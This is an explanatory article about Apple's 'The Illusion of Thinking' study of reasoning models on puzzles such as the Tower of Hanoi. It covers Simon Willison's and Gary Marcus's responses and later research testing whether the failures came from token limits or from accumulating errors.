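# Simon Willison on Apple's "The Illusion of Thinking" reasoning paper

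## What did Apple's researchers test, and what did they find?

Simon Willison is an independent software developer and a co-creator of the Django web framework. He has kept a blog since 2002, where he writes about large language models and their security. On 15 June 2025 he posted *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, a short response to Apple's research on the limits of AI reasoning. In it he sets aside the debate over what the results mean for the future of AI and asks whether the models are useful now.

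A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on large amounts of text. It processes text as tokens, which are often short words or parts of words, and produces its output one token at a time. At each step it computes which tokens are likely to come next, picks one and adds it to the text. The pick usually involves some chance, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. Researchers therefore ask each question many times.

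A reasoning model is an LLM trained further to write out intermediate steps before its answer. Much of that training is reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The intermediate text is called a reasoning trace or chain of thought. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes a chain of thought as a stream of synthetic text that comes before the answer to a complex query. Developers limit how many tokens a model may write in one reply, and the trace counts towards this output limit.

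Reasoning models score better than ordinary LLMs on many tests. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) wanted to know how much the extra text these models write helps, and whether their advantage lasts as problems get harder. They call the models large reasoning models, or LRMs.

### Why puzzles

Most tests of reasoning models use mathematics and programming problems. The Apple team objected that old exam questions and their solutions are all over the web, so a model may have been trained on them, which researchers call contamination. They added that an experimenter can't make a competition problem slightly harder while keeping everything else the same.

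They had some evidence for the first complaint. They compared reasoning models with ordinary ones on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, and on the 2024 and 2025 editions of the AIME, an American school competition. They measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right, and gave both kinds of model the same total number of tokens. The two kinds scored about the same on MATH-500. The reasoning models did better on the 2024 AIME, and their lead was larger on the 2025 AIME.

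That could mean that long reasoning traces help more on harder problems, or that the newest exam had leaked least into the training data, so memorization helped the ordinary models less. Human contestants did better in 2025 than in 2024, which suggests that the 2025 exam was, if anything, easier, but the models did worse on it. This points towards contamination, though two exams are limited evidence and Shojaee and colleagues leave the question open.

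Puzzles avoid some of these problems. An experimenter can add a disk or a block without changing the rules. The prompt can state every rule, so the model needs no outside knowledge, and a simple program can check each step of the answer. The authors also say that puzzles avoid contamination, but this is harder to accept because the Tower of Hanoi is a textbook exercise. In one of the traces they print, the model begins by remarking that this is a classic problem with a well-known algorithm.

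### The four puzzles

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and N disks of different sizes, stacked on the first peg with the largest at the bottom. The solver must move the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Apple's prompt numbers the disks from 1 (the smallest) and the pegs from 0. Here is the full solution for three disks, with each peg's contents listed from the bottom up:

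| Move | Disk | From peg | To peg | Peg 0 | Peg 1 | Peg 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3, 2 | empty | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2, 1 | empty |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 | empty | 2, 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | empty | 3, 2 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | 2 | empty | empty | 3, 2, 1 |

A model had to write each row as [disk, starting peg, destination peg], so the first move is [1, 0, 2]. The prompt included this seven-move answer as an example of the format.

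The table also shows why the number of moves grows so fast. Moves 1 to 3 shift the two smaller disks out of the way, move 4 shifts the largest, and moves 5 to 7 put the smaller two back on top. Solving for N disks therefore means solving for N − 1 disks twice, plus one move, for a total of 2^N − 1 moves. Five disks need 31 moves, eight need 255, and ten need 1,023.

Checker Jumping is played on a single row of squares, with N red checkers on the left, N blue ones on the right and one empty square between them. The goal is to swap the two colours. A checker can slide forward into the empty square or jump into it over one checker of the other colour, but it can never move backward. The shortest solution takes (N + 1)² − 1 moves. Every red checker has to pass every blue one, which takes N² jumps, and the remaining distance takes 2N slides. The total is 15 moves with three checkers a side and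 120 with ten, so the number of moves grows far more slowly than in Tower of Hanoi.

In River Crossing, N actors and their N agents have to cross a river in a small boat, which somebody must row back each time. An actor can't be with another actor's agent, on either bank or in the boat, unless their own agent is there too. The boat holds two people when there are two or three pairs, and three people when there are more. Three pairs need 11 crossings, and the number of crossings grows roughly linearly with the number of pairs.

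In Blocks World, N blocks start in two stacks in alphabetical order, with a third space free, and must end up in one stack that alternates between blocks from the original two. Only the top block of a stack can move. With four blocks, B starts on A and D starts on C, and the final stack must be D, B, C, A from the bottom up. The number of moves again grows roughly in proportion to the number of blocks.

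### How the test worked

The researchers mainly compared reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts. One pair was Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its "thinking" mode on and off. The other pair, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was the reasoning model R1 and V3, the ordinary LLM it is built on. The team chose these models because their developers let users read the reasoning traces. OpenAI does not show the traces of its o3-mini, so the researchers included that model only when comparing accuracy and token use.

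Each model got 25 tries at each size of each puzzle. The Claude and DeepSeek models could output up to 64,000 tokens per try, including the trace. The researchers told the models to write out the complete list of moves for every candidate solution they explored in the trace, as well as in the final answer. This made the traces longer, but it let the researchers extract the candidate solutions and check each one.

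A separate simulator for each puzzle then replayed the moves. For Hanoi, it checked that the peg existed and held a disk, that the named disk was on top, and that the disk would not land on a smaller one. It then compared the final position with the goal. A Hanoi answer did not have to be the shortest possible, but a single wrong move made it fail, so with ten disks, a model that got 1,022 moves right and one wrong scored the same as a model that got every move wrong.

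### What happened as the puzzles grew

On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did better. Accuracy for both kinds fell to about zero past a certain size, which varied with the model and the puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues call this collapse, and it happened at larger sizes for the reasoning models. In the Tower of Hanoi, Claude with thinking was nearly perfect at five disks and started to fail at around eight. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of its eight-disk puzzles and collapsed at nine.

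The researchers found the change in trace length the strangest result. Traces grew longer as the puzzles got harder, but began to shrink close to the size where accuracy collapsed, mostly while the models were well under their output limits. The drop was steepest for o3-mini and mildest for Claude. The researchers describe this as a fall in "reasoning effort" and take it as a sign of a basic limit on how these models scale. However, they measured effort by counting tokens, and a shorter trace does not by itself show why the model stopped.

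The researchers also looked at where in Claude's reasoning traces the correct answer appeared. On easy puzzles it often appeared early, and Claude then went on to explore wrong alternatives, a pattern researchers call overthinking. On medium puzzles the wrong attempts came first and the correct answer came late. On large puzzles no correct solution appeared, and Claude often stuck with an early mistake. In one example printed in the paper, Claude solved the two-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes three moves, and then went over the same solution six more times, partly because it kept returning to what looks like a typo in the prompt's description of the goal.

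The error in another printed trace is harder to excuse, because the River Crossing prompt included a correct five-crossing solution for two pairs, again as an example of the format. Working on that two-pair puzzle, Claude rejected several legal positions as illegal, then settled on a sequence that leaves an actor with the wrong agent at the third crossing, and declared it correct. The authors picked this trace, so it doesn't show how often such errors happened, but it does show a model misapplying a rule in a puzzle with only five moves.

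Claude did much better on Hanoi than on River Crossing. On ten-disk Hanoi, its first error typically came after about 100 correct moves. On River Crossing with three pairs, it made only about four valid crossings out of the 11 it needed. The same model could solve a 31-move Hanoi puzzle flawlessly and fail an 11-move River Crossing puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had seen few of the larger River Crossing puzzles in training because these are rare on the web. They add that the number of possibilities to search cannot explain the difference, since it is vastly smaller for an 11-move crossing than for a 255-move Hanoi solution. That comparison is weakened by the fact that a solver who knows the Hanoi procedure does not need to search. The training-data explanation is still plausible, but if familiarity matters this much, the number of moves is a poor measure of how hard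 a puzzle is for a model. Shojaee and colleagues accept this, and use puzzle size only to compare results within one puzzle.

### What the authors concluded

Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning models lack problem-solving abilities that carry over to larger problems, and that current methods "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". They based this partly on a further test in which the models did no better when the prompt included the solution procedure.

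The researchers list three fairly modest limitations. The puzzles cover a narrow range of reasoning and may not resemble real problems or problems that require knowledge. Most of the experiments ran through the companies' online interfaces, so the team could not look inside the models. The method also requires a program that can check every step, which less structured subjects do not allow. The first limitation matters most for anyone who wants to draw a general lesson, because writing out hundreds of moves without a mistake tests careful execution at least as much as working out what to do, and the score does not separate the two.

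The models are also old now, all dating from around the beginning of 2025, and the field soon moved on. Quanta Magazine mentions the Apple critique alongside the gold medals that reasoning models won soon afterwards at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The exact puzzle sizes at which Claude 3.7 Sonnet or DeepSeek-R1 failed are no guide to how later models perform.

Shojaee and colleagues posted the first version of the paper on 7 June 2025, and Willison answered it eight days later. Its Hanoi puzzles went up to 20 disks, which need at least 1,048,575 moves. The revised version appeared at NeurIPS 2025, a major machine-learning conference. It keeps the design and the main findings, omits the largest Hanoi and River Crossing cases, and adds another pair of models and an appendix of replies to critics.

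## What did Willison say about the paper?

Willison commented on the paper twice in June 2025, first in a press interview and then on his blog. Both comments are brief, and he doesn't work through Apple's experiments in either.

### The interview

Benj Edwards quoted Willison in an Ars Technica article on 11 June, four days after the paper came out. Willison told him that the Tower of Hanoi was "not exactly a sensible way to apply LLMs". He suggested that the models may simply have run out of tokens, and he attributed some of the paper's attention to an irresistible headline.

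Willison's remark about Hanoi is fair, since a few lines of ordinary code solve the puzzle perfectly. But the Apple team was using the puzzle as a test, and a good test doesn't have to be a practical use for LLMs. His remark about tokens matters more, because if the models ran out of tokens, their failures are poor evidence about reasoning. At this stage he raised this only as a possibility.

### The link post

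On 15 June, Willison linked to a newsletter post by Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a long-standing critic of LLMs. He kept Marcus's title, *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper – and why they fall short*, for his own post, but he doesn't agree that the replies fall short.

Willison writes a lot of posts like this. In *AI's Security Crisis*, an episode of the podcast Screaming in the Cloud from around the end of May 2025, he talked about publishing two or three things a day, many of them a link and a couple of paragraphs on why it interested him. He says he only skimmed the Apple paper.

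From that skim, he took the paper to be "a more thorough example" of the trick questions that people use to expose failings in LLMs. This impression fits only in part. A typical trick question, such as how many Rs there are in "strawberry", produces a single embarrassing answer. Apple's puzzles have no hidden catch, and the same model solves the small ones and fails the large ones. Willison does mention that the puzzles can be made larger. He had also seen similar results before. His page *105 posts tagged “llm-reasoning”* includes a quotation he posted in March 2025 about ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that people find fairly easy but on which public reasoning systems had scored in single digits.

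He then explains the failures by saying that the puzzles get harder until even reasoning models "run out of output tokens and fail to complete them". In the interview this was only a possibility, but here he states it as fact and offers no evidence. Just above, he quotes the paper's abstract, in which Shojaee and colleagues report that reasoning effort fell "despite having an adequate token budget", and he doesn't remark on the mismatch. He may have picked up the explanation from the rebuttals he had been reading, but he doesn't say so. He didn't compare the length of the answers with the output limit for each puzzle, which he would have needed to do to check the explanation.

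Willison's complaint that the paper got "way more attention than it warranted" is about its readers. He thinks the title attracted people who already believed that LLMs were overhyped junk. The paper certainly got plenty of attention. Marcus reports that more than 150,000 people read his first post on it, and that The Guardian ran an adaptation of the post. Neither fact shows who the readers were or whether the attention was deserved.

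Willison relies on other people's criticism. He had seen enough "well-reasoned rebuttals" that he didn't think the paper was worth digging into. He doesn't name any of the rebuttals, but he thanks Marcus for gathering the best ones in one place.

Willison is more positive about the models themselves. Reasoning models, he writes, can demonstrably solve many problems that earlier LLMs could not, which is why so many companies rushed to release them. The rush shows only that developers thought reasoning was worth paying for, not that it works. Apple's results are better evidence, since the reasoning models beat the ordinary ones on medium-sized puzzles. Willison adds, without giving an example, that the models get "even more interesting when you combine them with tools". Tools are outside software that a model can call while it works, such as a search engine or a program interpreter.

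Willison could have given several examples of LLMs being useful to him. In April 2025 he had written that AI-assisted search, the LLM feature he had wanted most for two and a half years, finally worked for research. In early May he described running Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on his laptop. It summarized short articles, wrote simple database queries and turned a paragraph of requirements into a Python program, though he thought it spent much too long "reasoning" about the program. These are one programmer's reports on his own work, without a comparison or a count of failures, but they support his statement that the models were already useful to him.

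In that statement, and in saying he isn't interested in whether LLMs lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), Willison is describing what he cares about. AGI is a hypothetical AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities, though definitions vary. No result on the Tower of Hanoi could refute either statement, and neither is evidence against the paper.

### The disagreement with Marcus

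Marcus had collected seven objections to the Apple paper and answered each. Willison makes some of them himself, in the interview or the post:

| Objection | Marcus's answer | Does Willison make it too? |
|---|---|---|
| People also struggle with large puzzles | True, but people build computers to do what they can't do reliably themselves | No |
| The answers were too long for the models to write out | Partly true, but the models also failed on puzzles with much shorter answers | Yes |
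| An intern wrote the paper | This attacks the author and ignores the work; she also shared the lead with a colleague who has a PhD | No |
| Bigger models might do better | True, but nobody knows in advance which model is big enough for a given problem | No |
| The models can solve the puzzles by writing code | True in some cases, but Apple wanted to see what they could do unaided | In part: he says tools make them more interesting |
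| There are only four puzzles, and Hanoi isn't a perfect one | Probably none is perfect, but many other studies agree with them | In part: he doubts that Hanoi is a sensible use of an LLM |
| Everyone knew that these models generalize poorly | True, so why expect them to lead to AGI? | In part: he groups the paper with earlier trick questions |

These rebuttals can hardly all be among the best, as Willison says they are, since one is a sneer at an intern. He also doesn't answer what Marcus says about them. He points out that Marcus had headlined an earlier post on the paper "a knockout blow for LLMs?", so it is no surprise that Marcus finds the objections unconvincing. That headline is a reason to expect Marcus not to change his mind, but it doesn't make him wrong about the eight-disk puzzle.

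Willison does take up Marcus's argument about AGI. He quotes the earlier post, *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, where Marcus describes the AGI he has always had in mind, one that combines human strengths with those of machines. Marcus has no interest in an "AGI" that can't do arithmetic. Willison also quotes him asking why, if everyone knew that the models generalize poorly, anyone thinks they are "the royal road to AGI". "And therein lies my disagreement," Willison replies. He cares only about whether LLMs "have useful applications today, once you've understood their limitations".

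Marcus's argument depends heavily on his standard for AGI. He admits that many people make mistakes on the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi, so failing it wouldn't rule out an AGI that only had to match an ordinary person. But Marcus also wants AGI to be as reliable as a calculator, so he counts the failure heavily against LLMs. Willison could have challenged that definition, but he declined to take up the question at all, so it is odd to call his response a disagreement.

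Marcus had already agreed with most of Willison's point about usefulness, writing in the same earlier post that for at least the next decade LLMs would have their uses, "especially for coding and brainstorming and writing". He also quoted Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University and another critic of reasoning models, who said that failing to learn an algorithm reliably is "not a complete deal killer on their use". When Marcus saw Willison's post, he replied that LLMs being somewhat useful didn't stop him from addressing "rampant but misguided claims of imminent AGI". Willison added this reply to his post as an update and didn't dispute it.

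It is possible to agree with both men, since LLMs could be useful today and never lead to AGI. Both are also suspicious of the AI companies. A few weeks before the exchange, Willison said on Screaming in the Cloud that the people best placed to judge whether AGI is coming can't be trusted on the subject, because they work for labs whose valuations depend on it. He found this frustrating, and it may be part of why he left the question alone. He also hoped that AI that made people obsolete would not arrive, and wanted tools that let people take on more ambitious projects.

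Willison and Marcus come closer to disagreeing about reliability. Besides discussing AGI, Marcus warns businesses that they can't drop a model such as Claude into a complex problem and expect it to work, because success on easy cases may give them false confidence. He cites a Salesforce study in which models scored only 35% on tasks that took several turns of conversation, and concludes that the current technology is "not to be trusted".

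Whether a tool like that is useful depends largely on how easily its user can catch the mistakes. Willison mostly writes software, and he pointed out on the podcast that programmers can test whether code works, so a wrong answer wastes some of his time. He also has about 25 years of experience to draw on, and said that without it he would have got nowhere with one AI-assisted website upgrade. A company that lets a model deal with customers unsupervised has no such protection. A model can be both useful to Willison and untrustworthy, but knowing that doesn't much help readers who don't know whether their situation is more like his or the company's.

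Willison's qualification brings him closer to Marcus than he seems to notice. If the models are useful once you understand their limitations, then research into those limitations ought to interest him, whatever it implies about AGI. He and Marcus directly disagree about whether this paper deserved its audience and whether the rebuttals were any good. Marcus said none of them were compelling. They can't both be right on these points, and the published results can help settle the objection about answer length.

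At least one reader, the technology blogger John Gruber, moved from something like Marcus's emphasis to Willison's. On 8 June, also after a skim, he wrote in Daring Fireball's *Apple Researchers Publish Paper on the Limits of Reasoning Models* (2025) that the paper showed "or at least strongly suggests" that these models don't reason at all and only match patterns in a more complex way. This went further than the paper's own conclusion and lends some support to Willison's worry about how people were reading it. On 17 June Gruber quoted the link post and wrote, "Count me in with Willison". He still found the question of what counts as reasoning interesting, but mostly wanted to know whether and how the systems were useful. He didn't withdraw his earlier reading, and he linked to Victor Martinez's reply to the most-cited rebuttal of the Apple paper.

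### What he wrote later

In *2025*, his annual review of LLMs, published on 31 December 2025, Willison admitted that it had taken him a while to understand what reasoning was useful for. Early demonstrations showed models solving logic puzzles and counting the Rs in "strawberry", neither of which he needed in his daily work. He now thought the real value was in driving tools. A reasoning model with tools can plan a task in several steps, carry out some of them and change its plan based on the results.

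Here he gave the examples that the June post lacked. Search had become good enough to answer many of his more complex research questions, and a model could trace an error back through the layers of a large program to its cause. He had also changed his mind about agents, which he defines as LLMs that run tools in a loop to achieve a goal. At the start of 2025 he predicted that they wouldn't happen, but by the end of the year he was calling them "extraordinarily useful", above all for coding and search.

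In the same review, Willison praised the models' gold-medal performances at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which he thought notable because the problems were new and the models had no tools. "Turns out sufficiently advanced LLMs can do math after all!" he wrote. Olympiad mathematics is about as irrelevant to his work as the Tower of Hanoi, so this praise is a little inconsistent with his position in June, when he treated puzzle results as beside the point.

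Willison has mostly quoted other people on AGI. On 7 January 2026 Willison (2026) posted a quotation from the writer Robin Sloan that begins "AGI is here!", though that doesn't mean he agrees with it. His own remarks are more practical. In an entry of 2 November 2026, listed in his *All recent content*, he mocked a US executive order that had led the Census Bureau to ask businesses about "Super Intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence. He wrote the entry to update a chart of how many firms use AI. Among the largest firms, the share had risen from about 30% in February to about 40% in October.

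He also began running tests rather like Apple's. In a post from the second half of 2026, listed in Willison's *106 posts tagged “llm-reasoning”*, he repeated an old experiment in which a model adds two numbers of up to 13 digits each and gives the answer in words. He ran Qwen3.8 27B, a later Alibaba model, on his own hardware to be sure it had no calculator. With reasoning off, it got 1,195 of 5,070 sums right (23.57%), and accuracy fell from 97% for two single-digit numbers to zero for two 13-digit numbers. With reasoning on, which was much slower, he tried one sum for each combination of lengths, and the model got 167 of 169 right.

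This matches part of what Apple found, since writing out the steps let the model handle much larger problems. One try per combination is a small sample, but the gap is far too large to be luck. The numbers stopped at 13 digits, so the test can't show at what size the reasoning version would have failed too. Apple's finding that reasoning models also fail on large enough problems was the one people were arguing about in 2025.

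On 3 November 2026 Willison discussed researchers' report that LLMs could look at the raw numbers inside a small neural network and work out which computer game it had learned to play. The researchers had also tested what models could do to other networks using code. Willison treated these as separate questions and called the one without tools "the more interesting of the two". He tried it on his laptop with the same Qwen model, which identified Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout but mistook Freeway, a more obscure Atari game, for something like Pac-Man. The Pac-Man answer took 46 minutes and 43,506 reasoning tokens. He was impressed, but he thought some of the wider commentary on the research was unjustified, and he wasn't ready to declare that the age of source code was over.

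## Did the models fail because they ran out of tokens?

Willison's explanation holds for the largest Tower of Hanoi puzzles, but the models began to fail on much smaller ones, where they had plenty of tokens left.

A move such as [1, 0, 2] takes about ten tokens to write. The figure comes from an X user who posts as Lisan al Galib and who reran Apple's Hanoi prompts. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the results in *Give Me a Reason(ing Model)*. Apple's prompt asks for the complete list of moves in the reasoning trace and again in the final answer, so a model that follows the instructions writes the solution at least twice:

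| Disks | Moves | Tokens for one list | Tokens for two lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 620 |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 2,540 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 5,100 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 20,460 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 81,900 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 163,820 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | about 10.5 million | about 21 million |

The Claude and DeepSeek models could output at most 64,000 tokens, which is enough to write out a 12-disk solution once but not twice, and too few for a 13-disk solution. The first version of Apple's paper tested up to 20 disks, so these models' scores of zero above 12 disks are not evidence about their reasoning. Shojaee and colleagues dropped those sizes from the revised version. They kept the 12-disk puzzle, though a model that followed the prompt would have had to write that solution twice and would have run out of tokens.

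At eight disks, two full lists use only about 8% of the limit. Marcus made much the same point in the post Willison linked to, though he granted that the Apple team should have addressed the token objection.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, made a better version of that objection. A model needs tokens for its working as well as for the list of moves, and he thought that many of the puzzles would clearly take far more than 50,000. At eight disks, a model that leaves room for its final answer has about 240 tokens to work out each move, which is generous. At ten disks it has about 53, which it could easily use up by writing down the move and the contents of all three pegs. A model could therefore run out of tokens from about ten disks, but DeepSeek-R1 had already collapsed at nine and Claude had started to fail at around eight.

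The mistakes also came too early for the token limit to explain them. When a model runs out of tokens, its list breaks off, but the moves before that point can all be right. Shojaee and colleagues report that the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 with eight disks, and around move 100 with ten. If the limit had been the problem, the traces should also have clustered near 64,000 tokens, but they got shorter instead.

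Running out of tokens does not explain the failures on two of the other puzzles. Models collapsed on Checker Jumping with four checkers a side, which takes 24 moves, and on River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. Either answer needs a few hundred tokens at most.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation directly in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. They asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to solve the Tower of Hanoi a fixed number of moves at a time, with each request starting where the last one ended, so no single answer was long. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks. When two copies of it took turns, they struggled with four or more disks, mostly because they shuffled disks back and forth in legal moves. Gemini 2.5 Pro was not one of the models Apple tested, and it had only ten tries at each size, but the result is hard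 to reconcile with the idea that the output limit caused the models to fail.

Willison was reasonable to suggest in the interview that the models might have run out of tokens. His post states this as fact, which is wrong for the failures at seven to nine disks, and those are the failures that need explaining.

### The rebuttal that Claude helped write

The most popular rebuttal of Apple's paper, Opus and Lawsen's *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), tried to support the token explanation with different arithmetic. (C. Opus is Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4, and Alex Lawsen worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.) They assumed that Apple made the models print the whole list of moves again at every step. On that assumption, the number of tokens grows with the square of the number of moves, roughly 5 × (2^N − 1)² for N disks. They calculated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1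 would hit the token limit at seven or eight disks, where the collapse began.

"The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking" makes two mistakes in its token estimate. It assumes the models had to write out the full list of moves again for each move, but Apple asked for the list only once for each candidate solution. Its formula also doesn't support its claim that the models had enough tokens for seven or eight disks. For seven disks the formula gives 5 × 127² = 80,645 tokens, which is over the limit, so the models should have managed no more than six. Yet R1 solved 18.2% of its eight-disk puzzles, which by this formula would have taken about 325,000 tokens each.

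Their complaint about River Crossing is correct. Six or more pairs can't cross in a three-person boat without breaking the rules, and Apple scored the models on such puzzles anyway. Shojaee and colleagues left these cases out of the revision, but they say only that the puzzle's dynamics "shift considerably" at that size and don't say that it was impossible. They add that the models had mostly collapsed by three pairs, which is a solvable puzzle.

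That reply holds for the models Apple tested, but not for every model of the time. In tests by Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with two or three pairs and a boat for two. It struggled with four and especially five pairs and a boat for three, where few solutions exist, but solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four. The 100-pair puzzle is easier than its size suggests, because with four seats one pair can ferry the others over one pair at a time, repeating the same pattern for 197 crossings.

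Opus and Lawsen also asked four models for a program that would print the 15-disk Hanoi solution, rather than the solution itself. They report very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, but admit that they ran too few trials for proper statistics. Apple had tested only one of the four models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Writing a program to solve the puzzle is also a different task from working through the moves.

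The Decoder reports that Lawsen described the comment as a joke full of errors and found its spread "kind of scary". Kellogg (2025) quotes Lawsen as saying that he had intended "obvious satire", but realized he had "messed up" when a researcher told him that real conference submissions were often about as good. Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, took some pleasure in this and called it pathetic that people were still passing the comment around as if it were convincing. Most of the comment deserves that criticism, but its objection to River Crossing was right.

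### Did the models give up?

The software engineer Sean Goedecke tried some of Apple's prompts on DeepSeek-R1 and read the traces. In a ten-disk trace quoted in *The illusion of "The Illusion of Thinking"* (Goedecke, 2025), R1 calculates that the solution takes 1,023 moves, writes that "generating all those moves manually is impossible" and then looks for a shortcut, which it doesn't find. Goedecke argues that past eight or nine disks, the puzzle tests whether a model can invent a shortcut rather than whether it can work through the moves. This would explain why the traces got shorter. Lisan al Galib saw something similar in Claude. Above about seven disks, it wrote out the algorithm and then its answer, without working through the individual moves.

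Kevin Bryan, an economist at the University of Toronto, thinks reinforcement learning trains reasoning models to do what he would do if given five minutes for an hour's work: "I'll probably give you an approximate solution or a heuristic". Benj Edwards quotes him in the Ars Technica article *New Apple study challenges whether AI models truly “reason” through problems*. Bryan said that performance keeps rising as models use more tokens, but that the public can't see this because the companies' released models try not to "overthink". He didn't name the benchmarks that show this rise. Lawrence Chan of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, calls the shorter traces evidence of "good judgment" in a passage that The Decoder quotes.

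These explanations fit the short traces better than the wrong answers. Shojaee and colleagues say they analysed only responses in the requested format, with a list of moves, so their results should exclude responses in which a model declined to give one. The failures they describe are lists containing a wrong move, often after dozens of right ones.

Skipping the working may still have caused those mistakes, since a model that writes hundreds of moves without tracking the pegs is likely to make errors. This fits the odd result that Claude got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with 12. In the standard solutions, the first 1,023 moves of the 12-disk puzzle are the same as the ten-disk solution, because the solver begins by moving the ten smallest disks to the third peg. Claude therefore failed sooner on the same moves. Neither the moves nor their number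 can explain that, but a change in how the model tackled the larger puzzle could.

Goedecke later added a note saying the best objection he had seen was that he had focused on the Tower of Hanoi and neglected the puzzles where models failed after far fewer moves. He didn't answer it in the note, and a model hardly needs a shortcut to write out 11 river crossings.

### Small errors add up

A model can also fail a long puzzle by making occasional mistakes. If it gets each move right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets t moves right in a row with probability p^t. At 99% per move, it would solve about 73% of five-disk puzzles, 28% of seven-disk ones, 8% of eight-disk ones and almost no ten-disk ones. At 99.9% per move, it would solve about 77% at eight disks and 36% at ten. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves, which roughly squares the chance of success, so even a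 small error rate produces a steep drop in the share of puzzles solved.

The simple formula doesn't quite fit Apple's results. A first mistake around move 100 implies an error rate of about 1% per move. At that rate, Claude should have failed about a quarter of the five-disk puzzles, but it solved nearly all of them. Its error rate must have been higher on the larger puzzles or risen as the answer got longer.

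*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) found that error rates do rise over a long task. The researchers gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then gave them one word per turn and asked for the running total, which requires no planning. Nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B answering without a reasoning trace, got through 15 turns without a mistake less than half the time. The researchers then rewrote the earlier turns to contain wrong totals. The more errors they inserted, the worse the models did on later turns, an effect they call self-conditioning. Reasoning models didn't show this effect, so it can't easily explain why R1 or Claude with thinking failed in Apple's tests.

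Sinha and colleagues argue that the models in the Apple paper knew the right plan, because they followed it correctly for many moves, and that they failed while carrying it out. This is convincing for the Tower of Hanoi but less so for River Crossing, where Claude made only about four valid crossings.

Some critics had blamed the randomness in how models pick tokens, and Shojaee and colleagues tested this on R1. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the model always picks the most likely token. With normal sampling, R1 succeeded 18.2% of the time at eight disks and collapsed at nine, while at temperature zero it collapsed at eight. On Blocks World, it solved 44.1% of the four-block puzzles with normal sampling but collapsed on them at temperature zero. Unlucky picks were therefore not the main cause, and randomness seems to have helped a little.

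The temperature-zero test doesn't rule out compounding errors. If the most likely token is wrong at one move in 100, the model will still make that mistake without random sampling. Repeated runs at temperature zero also produce nearly identical text, so the test amounts to little more than one try per puzzle size, on a single model.

### Supplying the algorithm

If the models failed because they couldn't work out what to do, giving them the algorithm should have helped. Shojaee and colleagues added pseudocode for the standard recursive solution to the Hanoi prompt, and the models still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. Goedecke found this unsurprising because the algorithm appears repeatedly in training data, so the models already knew it. That is a fair objection to treating the pseudocode as new help, but if the models already knew the algorithm, they were failing to carry it out,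 as Apple also concluded.

In the revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues answered the objection by repeating the test on Checker Jumping, which they thought was less familiar to the models. They again saw no meaningful improvement, and they say the models only had to execute the steps. But the pseudocode they print is a search, so a model following it still has to find the solution. The search goes along the board, tries moving each red checker right and each blue one left by one or two squares, and backtracks when it gets stuck. The pseudocode doesn't specify which move is correct or define the function that tries the moves.

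Apple could have given the models a direct procedure for Checker Jumping. The board has only one empty square, so each colour has at most one legal move, and the solver only needs to know which colour goes next. With three checkers a side, red moves once, blue twice, red three times, blue three times, red three times, blue twice and red once. Without a test of a procedure like this, the Checker Jumping result doesn't show that models fail to follow a known procedure.

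*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) includes a cleaner version of the Hanoi test. The puzzle always has ten disks, and only the number of opening moves requested increases. The prompt also gives a rule for choosing the disk. When the move number is written in binary, the position of the last 1, counted from the right, is the number of the disk to move. Move 6 is 110 in binary, so disk 2 moves. Accuracy still collapsed as the list of moves grew, even though the model didn't have to work out a method. Apple was therefore right that supplying the algorithm doesn't prevent the collapse, and the most likely reason is that errors accumulate.

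### Longer tasks

Other researchers have since found the same weakness in their own tests. In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026), the models' average accuracy at following arithmetic procedures fell by about 43% as the procedures grew from five steps to 95. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) extends Apple's approach to nine kinds of puzzle and attributes the sharp collapse on the Tower of Hanoi to solutions longer than a model can keep track of.

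However, models can now complete far more steps before they fail. Sinha and colleagues also had models do many steps of the running-total task in a single reply. Without a reasoning trace, DeepSeek-V3 failed at even four steps, while R1 managed more than 100, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. Small gains in accuracy per step greatly increase the number of steps a model can complete. Under the simple formula, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing about 69 steps, and one that is right 99.9% of the time has the same chance of completing about 693. These results are evidence against a fundamental barrier near the sizes where the models Apple tested failed, although even GPT-5 has a limit.

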